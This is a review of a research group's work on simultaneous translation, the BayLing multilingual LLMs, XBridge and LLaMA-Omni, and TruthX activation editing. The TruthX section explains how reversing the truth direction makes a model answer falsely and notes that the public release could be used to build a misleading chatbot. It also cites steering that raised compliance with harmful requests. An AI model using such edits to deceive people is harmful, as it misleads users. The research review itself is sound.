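LLMs translate better than these small models, but the usual methods of training models when to translate don't suit them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore combined the two in *Agent-SiMT*. The Hidden Markov Transformer decides when to read and write, and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chooses the words. Both models use a shared memory that holds the source words and the translation so far. Because the models break words into different tokens, the program converts the timing decisions from tokens to whole words. It also sets a minimum and maximum delay, in case the small model makes an extreme decision.

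Guo and colleagues tuned the LLM on 100,000 pairs of complete sentences. They also tried tuning it on sentences cut short by a wait-5 rule, the kind of training that had helped Ma and colleagues' smaller models, but the score fell from 31.3 to 1.0 BLEU. They say the two cut sentences in a pair often don't match in meaning, so the LLM learned to write text unrelated to the source.

On German to English, the combination scored more than either older method, but it was much slower:

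| System | AL (words) | BLEU | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-k | 3.85 | 25.83 | 108.0 |
| Hidden Markov Transformer | 4.73 | 29.10 | 32.5 |
| Agent-SiMT | 4.20 | 30.60 | 9.9 |

Ten words per second is still faster than people talk, but the lost time changes the comparison. When Guo and colleagues included computing time in the delay on English to German, Agent-SiMT scored 26.87 BLEU at about two seconds, and the Hidden Markov Transformer scored 27.11. Agent-SiMT was clearly ahead only on COMET, a score from a neural network trained to predict human judgements of translations, with 79.1 against 74.5. COMET penalizes correct translations less than BLEU does for using different words, so the improvement was probably real, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggests. At short delays, Agent-SiMT was also hardly better than the older model on sentences with a lot of reordering,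 because even a better translator can't translate a verb it hasn't received.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then dropped the second model. In *Large Language Models Are Read/Write Policy-Makers for Simultaneous Generation*, an off-the-shelf LLM decides the timing itself. It starts from the policy with the shortest delay and waits longer where that is worthwhile.

### Continuous speech

All of these systems work on one sentence or short recording at a time. A lecture has no such boundaries, and the survey *Recent Advances in End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* lists long continuous speech among the field's main open problems. The group built StreamUni with the car maker Li Auto to address this problem (Guo, Li and colleagues, *StreamUni*, 2025). It uses a single speech-language model, an LLM that also accepts audio, to divide the speech into segments, decide when to write, and translate.

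After each new chunk of 320 or 640 milliseconds, the model transcribes the current segment from its beginning. If the transcript has C words and the system has written w words of translation, it may write C − k − w more. For example, if k = 3, the transcript has five words and the system has written one, it can write one more. The output so stays k words behind the transcript. This is close to the old wait-k rule, but it counts words recognized in the speech, so it adapts to pauses and fast talkers. It doesn't adapt to word order, so with "Ich habe den Brief gestern", the system would still have to guess the verb.

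The system also uses the transcript to divide the speech into segments. It ends a segment when the transcript has stayed the same for three chunks in a row, which usually means silence, or when a new sentence follows a full stop or similar mark. It then finishes translating the segment and discards its audio and text so that the input doesn't keep growing.

Guo and colleagues tuned Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal on about 100 hours of speech for each language direction. For English to Chinese, half of the speech came from recordings cut off at random points, each paired with its transcript up to the cut and the full translation. Tuning on complete recordings alone reduced the transcription error rate on incomplete recordings from 31.6% to 27.8%, and adding the cut-off recordings reduced it to 20.7%. The transcript that controls the timing of the translation still has about one error for every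 five words.

StreamUni scored higher than earlier systems on all four translation directions tested. A better base model explains some of this, but the same tuned model did worse when it followed a simpler rule of writing one word per chunk. On whole TED talks, which average more than ten minutes, Guo and colleagues compared the system's segments with segments marked by people. For English to German, the system's segments led to a higher COMET score (83.4 against 82.5) but a lower BLEU score (31.6 against 32.5). The pattern was the same for English to Spanish. Automatic segmentation therefore seems to have little effect on translation quality, at least for rehearsed talks by one speaker.

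Computing time is a bigger open question here than for StreamSpeech. A much larger model has to transcribe the segment again after every chunk, but the main comparisons use AL and related measures of waiting.

The tests also cover a narrow range of languages. Every language pair used to test the Hidden Markov Transformer, StreamSpeech, Agent-SiMT and StreamUni includes English. None includes Japanese or Korean, which put the verb last even in simple sentences and would be a harder test of timing. *SimulU* (2026), other researchers' method for translating long speech without additional training, covers eight language pairs. StreamUni doesn't need much data, so it should be fairly easy to extend, but only to languages its base model already handles.

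## Large language models: languages, speech and truthfulness

Feng's group published its first large language model, BayLing, in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. The group used translation to teach the model other things. It also continued its research on translation itself, and ICT/CAS's 2023 publication list includes papers on ordinary and simultaneous translation alongside BayLing. The group already had some experience with chatbots, including a 2022 paper that put them through mental health assessments.

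### BayLing

BayLing is built on LLaMA, a Meta model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens of mostly English text and much weaker in other languages. The usual remedy is expensive because it requires further training on large amounts of Chinese text and then writing a new set of Chinese instructions. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried a cheaper method in *BayLing*. They assumed that LLaMA already contained most of the necessary knowledge and mainly needed training to match Chinese expressions with English ones.

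Zhang and colleagues trained the model on interactive translation, in which a user asks for a translation and then for changes. In their example, the user supplies a line of Chinese verse about distant friends, then asks for a rhyme, for a version that begins with "Long distance", and finally for one of ten words or fewer. Such conversations give the model practice in matching two languages and in following instructions over several turns. Because a translation has a clearly defined meaning, the team could generate the conversations automatically. They made 160,000, mostly in Chinese and English with a little German and French. They added two public collections, 52,000 single instructions from Alpaca and 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT, and used the combined data to tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

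Zhang and colleagues report that the larger model reached 95% of GPT-4's translation ability. That figure is a ratio of COMET scores, which makes weak systems look good. From Chinese to English, BayLing-13B scored 77.7 and GPT-4 82.8, but Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model tuned only on the 52,000 single instructions, still scored 73.4, or 89% of GPT-4's score. In BLEU, BayLing-13B reached only 74% of GPT-4's score (20.1 against 27.2). Vicuna-13B is a fairer comparison, because it also comes from LLaMA but was tuned only on ShareGPT conversations. BayLing-13B beat it by 4.4 COMET points into English and 5.5 into Chinese, so the translation data probably helped.

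In the human evaluation, five annotators who had passed an advanced Chinese exam for English majors worked with five systems on 60 sentences, half Chinese and half English. They made four requests per sentence without knowing which system was which, then scored and ranked the results. The table shows the share of cases in which each system ranked first.

| | ChatGPT | BayLing-13B | BayLing-7B | Vicuna-13B | ChatGLM-6B |
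|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 50% | 18% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Following instructions | 40% | 30% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Several turns | 48% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded from this evaluation that BayLing had 96% of ChatGPT's interactive ability. The gap was much wider in the rankings, where annotators preferred ChatGPT's translations almost three times as often as BayLing's. BayLing-13B came close to ChatGPT on requests about vocabulary, grammar and style but fell behind on creative ones.

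Exam results gave some evidence that knowledge had transferred from English to Chinese. On the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, BayLing-13B answered 32.1% of questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for Vicuna-13B and 31.8% for ChatGLM-6B, a smaller model trained on a large amount of Chinese text. BayLing scored higher than ChatGLM in physics, chemistry and biology but lower in history, with 34% against 54%. One would expect this if the method only transfers knowledge contained in the English text, which probably covered chemistry better than Chinese history.

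BayLing's abilities also transferred unevenly to languages outside its translation data. It reached 93% of GPT-3.5's level when translating from them into English, but 82% when translating from English into them. *AlignX* (2025) reports a wider gap for BayLing-7B, which averaged 21.6 (apparently in BLEU) when translating from nine languages into English, but 0.6 into Arabic and 0.5 into Hindi. In 2024, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues followed BayLing with *BayLing 2*, which again addressed the problem that LLM abilities are concentrated in a few widely used languages.

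### XBridge

Bu and Feng (2026), in *Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core*, took a different approach and left the other languages outside the LLM. Their system, XBridge, joins an LLM to NLLB, an existing translation model that covers 200 languages. If a user asks a question in Swahili:

1. NLLB's encoder, the half that takes in text, turns the question into vectors that represent its meaning.
2. A small mapping network converts these vectors into ones the LLM can use, and the LLM writes an answer in English.
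3. A second mapping network converts the LLM's internal representations of that answer for NLLB's decoder, the half that produces text, and the decoder writes the answer in Swahili.

The LLM itself doesn't change. The third step is the hardest, because the decoder learned to work with vectors from its own encoder and the LLM's are different. Bu and Feng therefore run the English answer through NLLB's encoder as well, and train the second mapping network to produce similar vectors. The two models split text into different tokens, so the two lists of vectors may differ in length. To compare them anyway, the program uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to spread one list over the other:

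D = min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ, summed over i and j

Here cᵢⱼ is the distance between encoder vector i and LLM vector j, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight the program moves from i to j. If "unhappy" is one token for the encoder and two for the LLM, the program can divide the encoder token's weight between the two LLM tokens.

Bu and Feng first checked the connections with plain translation from English, measured in BLEU:

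| | Bengali | Swahili | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 13.18 | 19.31 | 25.40 | 36.24 |
| XBridge with Llama 3 8B | 28.42 | 34.68 | 20.12 | 35.45 |
| NLLB alone | 32.83 | 36.28 | 19.07 | 39.91 |

XBridge helped a lot in Bengali and Swahili but lowered the score in Japanese, where the LLM was already better than NLLB. For translation alone, NLLB is probably the better choice, since it had the higher average over all the languages tested (31.0 against 29.8). The combination is meant for tasks that a translation model can't do, such as solving mathematics problems or summarizing articles in Swahili. Bu and Feng report that XBridge outperformed strong alternatives on these tasks too, especially in languages with little training data. One alternative was to translate the question into English and the answer back.

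### Spoken conversation

LLaMA-Omni applies the group's work on live speech translation to conversation. A speech encoder turns the user's voice into vectors, the LLM generates a reply, and a speech decoder turns the reply into sound.

*WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, describes the decoder as working in parallel. The decoder takes the LLM's internal representations of the reply and produces codes for short pieces of sound. A reply needs many more sound codes than text tokens, so the program first expands the sequence by a fixed factor λ. With λ = 20, a reply of ten tokens gives 200 positions. The decoder then fills these positions using CTC, the technique with blanks that the group also used in its parallel translation models and StreamSpeech. A separate component turns the codes into audio one chunk at a time, so the user can hear the beginning of the reply before the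 rest is ready. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) calls this method efficient because it avoids step-by-step prediction.

The group changed this design in LLaMA-Omni 2. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) lists the first model at the ICLR conference and the second at ACL's annual meeting, both in 2025. The second model uses "autoregressive streaming speech synthesis", according to its paper's subtitle. This should make the speech smoother but requires more steps.

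### How TruthX works

An LLM may answer a question correctly in one context and falsely in another. The network then has the information, so it may be possible to get a true answer without teaching it new facts. In *TruthX*, Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) tried to do this by changing the model's internal representations while it writes. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), did something similar in selected attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens. TruthX can edit more of the network. It also separates truthfulness from meaning, so that changing one does less damage to the other.

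Training requires questions that each have a true and a false answer. For "Are you a human?", the true answer could be "No, I'm an AI assistant" and the false one "Yes, I'm Bob". The program runs the LLM on the question with each answer and records the vectors that each layer computes. It keeps only the vectors for tokens that occur in both answers, such as "I'm". At each layer, the two vectors for "I'm" represent the same word and differ mainly because one answer is true and the other false.

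In Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of these vectors, x, has 4,096 numbers. Zhang and colleagues pass x to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Their autoencoder produces two vectors of 1,024 numbers each, h_truth for truthfulness and h_sem for meaning, and a decoder rebuilds x from both.

Contrastive training gives the two vectors their separate roles by pulling similar examples together and pushing different ones apart. For h_truth, all tokens from true answers belong together, whatever the word, and so do all tokens from false answers. For h_sem, the two versions of the same token belong together and different tokens belong apart. The loss for a vector s is

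−log [ Σ exp(sim(s, s′)/0.1) over vectors s′ of the same class / Σ exp(sim(s, s′)/0.1) over both classes ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose s has a similarity of 0.8 to one vector of its own class and 0.6 to one of the other class. The loss is then −log[e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶)], or about 0.13. If training reduces the second similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002.

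The program also practises editing. It swaps h_truth between the true and false versions of a token and trains the decoder to rebuild the opposite version. After training, it computes the truthful direction δ, which is the average h_truth of the true examples minus the average of the false ones. When the LLM answers a new question, TruthX edits x in two steps:

Δ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth + δ)) − Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth − δ))

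x̂ = x + α × Δ

Dec is the decoder, Attn is an operation that combines the two short vectors, and α is the strength of the edit. Suppose h_truth had only two numbers, averaging (2, 1) for true examples and (0, 3) for false ones. Then δ is (2, −2). For a token with h_truth = (1, 2), TruthX decodes once with (3, 0) and once with (−1, 4), keeping the meaning the same. The difference between the two results is Δ, and the LLM continues with x̂ instead of x. TruthX does this in only ten of the model's 64 modules, where it best separates true from false.

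### Results on TruthfulQA

Zhang and colleagues tested TruthX mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They divided the questions in two and always tested on the part they had not used for training. For open answers, two tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always declining to comment. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Truth Forest extends ITI.

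| | True | Informative | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0 | 86.3 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
| ITI | 41.7 | 77.7 | 32.4 | 34.6 |
| Truth Forest | 67.4 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 36.7 |
| TruthX | 73.0 | 89.7 | 65.5 | 54.2 |

Across 13 models, TruthX raised the combined score by about 20 percentage points on average and the multiple-choice score by 15. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Zhang and colleagues used for most of their analysis, gained the most on the combined score, 33.6 points, while ChatGLM3-6B gained only 2.3.

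Reversing the edit makes false answers more common. With −δ in place of δ, the multiple-choice score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 34.6% to 15.5%, while random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that δ is related to truth, at least on these questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked the unedited model what type of animal it was, it answered "I am a human." With TruthX it replied that it was a computer program, and with the reversed edit it answered "I am a dragon." Through its GitHub account, ICTNLP, the group offers a version of Llama 2 with TruthX built in and lets users adjust the edit, so someone could also use it to build a chatbot that misleads people.

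### Limits and later criticism

TruthX improved results much less on other benchmarks. After training on TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 54.9% to 59.6%, but its gains on TriviaQA and the three parts of FACTOR, a test of factual accuracy, were 1.2 points or less. Many of these questions test whether a model has a fact at all, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TruthX can't add knowledge.

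It also needs access to a model's internal vectors and separate training for each model family. A version trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on the closely related Llama 2 and Vicuna. But when Zhang and colleagues applied a version trained on the unrelated Baichuan2-Chat to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the latter's multiple-choice score fell to 6.2%, lower than with the deliberately reversed edit.

In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) objected to the assumption that one direction suits every question. They compared the vectors for true and false answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found a rough general trend, but for many questions the best correction went against it. Their method computes a separate correction for each question. The objection applies only partly to TruthX, because although its δ is the same for every question, the decoder turns δ into a different Δ for each token.

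Research on simpler, linear truth directions has found similar problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that these directions change with the layer, the task and the instructions, and can do no better than chance when a question involves counting over a list of more than two items. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), edits changed a model's confidence but didn't reliably change its answer. TruthX's encoder isn't linear, so it may avoid some of these problems.

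Newer models may no longer need such edits. The 13 unedited models in the TruthX paper had combined scores between 15% and 41%. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured 61% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no intervention. On a sample of 100 questions, ITI at its best setting lowered the Llama model's score from 59% to 56%. That sample is too small to prove that ITI does harm, but large enough to reveal a gain of 20 points. Asking the model to reason before answering raised its score by 12 points.

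Sun also found that the choice of judge can determine the result. One learned method scored a point above the unedited model with one judge and 21 points below it with another. TruthX's open-answer results also depend on judge models, but its multiple-choice results don't. Sun didn't test TruthX, so it's unclear how much it would help a current model. One warning sign in the original results is that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had by far the best multiple-choice score before editing, gained only 4.2 points on that measure.

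Editing a model for truthfulness can also have side effects. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that steering a model towards true answers made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues found that methods for reducing factual errors often make a model less faithful to the material it is working from, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues checked that TruthX's answers stayed fluent, but their main experiments don't cover either effect.

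The group also worked on false information from outside the model, for example in a document a user supplies. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) presents a method that masks untruthful terms in the input so they are less likely to mislead the model.

### AI safety affiliation and recent work

Since 2024, Feng's papers have listed the academy's Key Laboratory of AI Safety, now a State Key Laboratory at ICT/CAS, among her affiliations. The affiliation doesn't reveal her own views on AI risk or governance.

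ICT/CAS's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also lists BayLing-Duplex, an undated model whose name suggests it can listen and speak at the same time.
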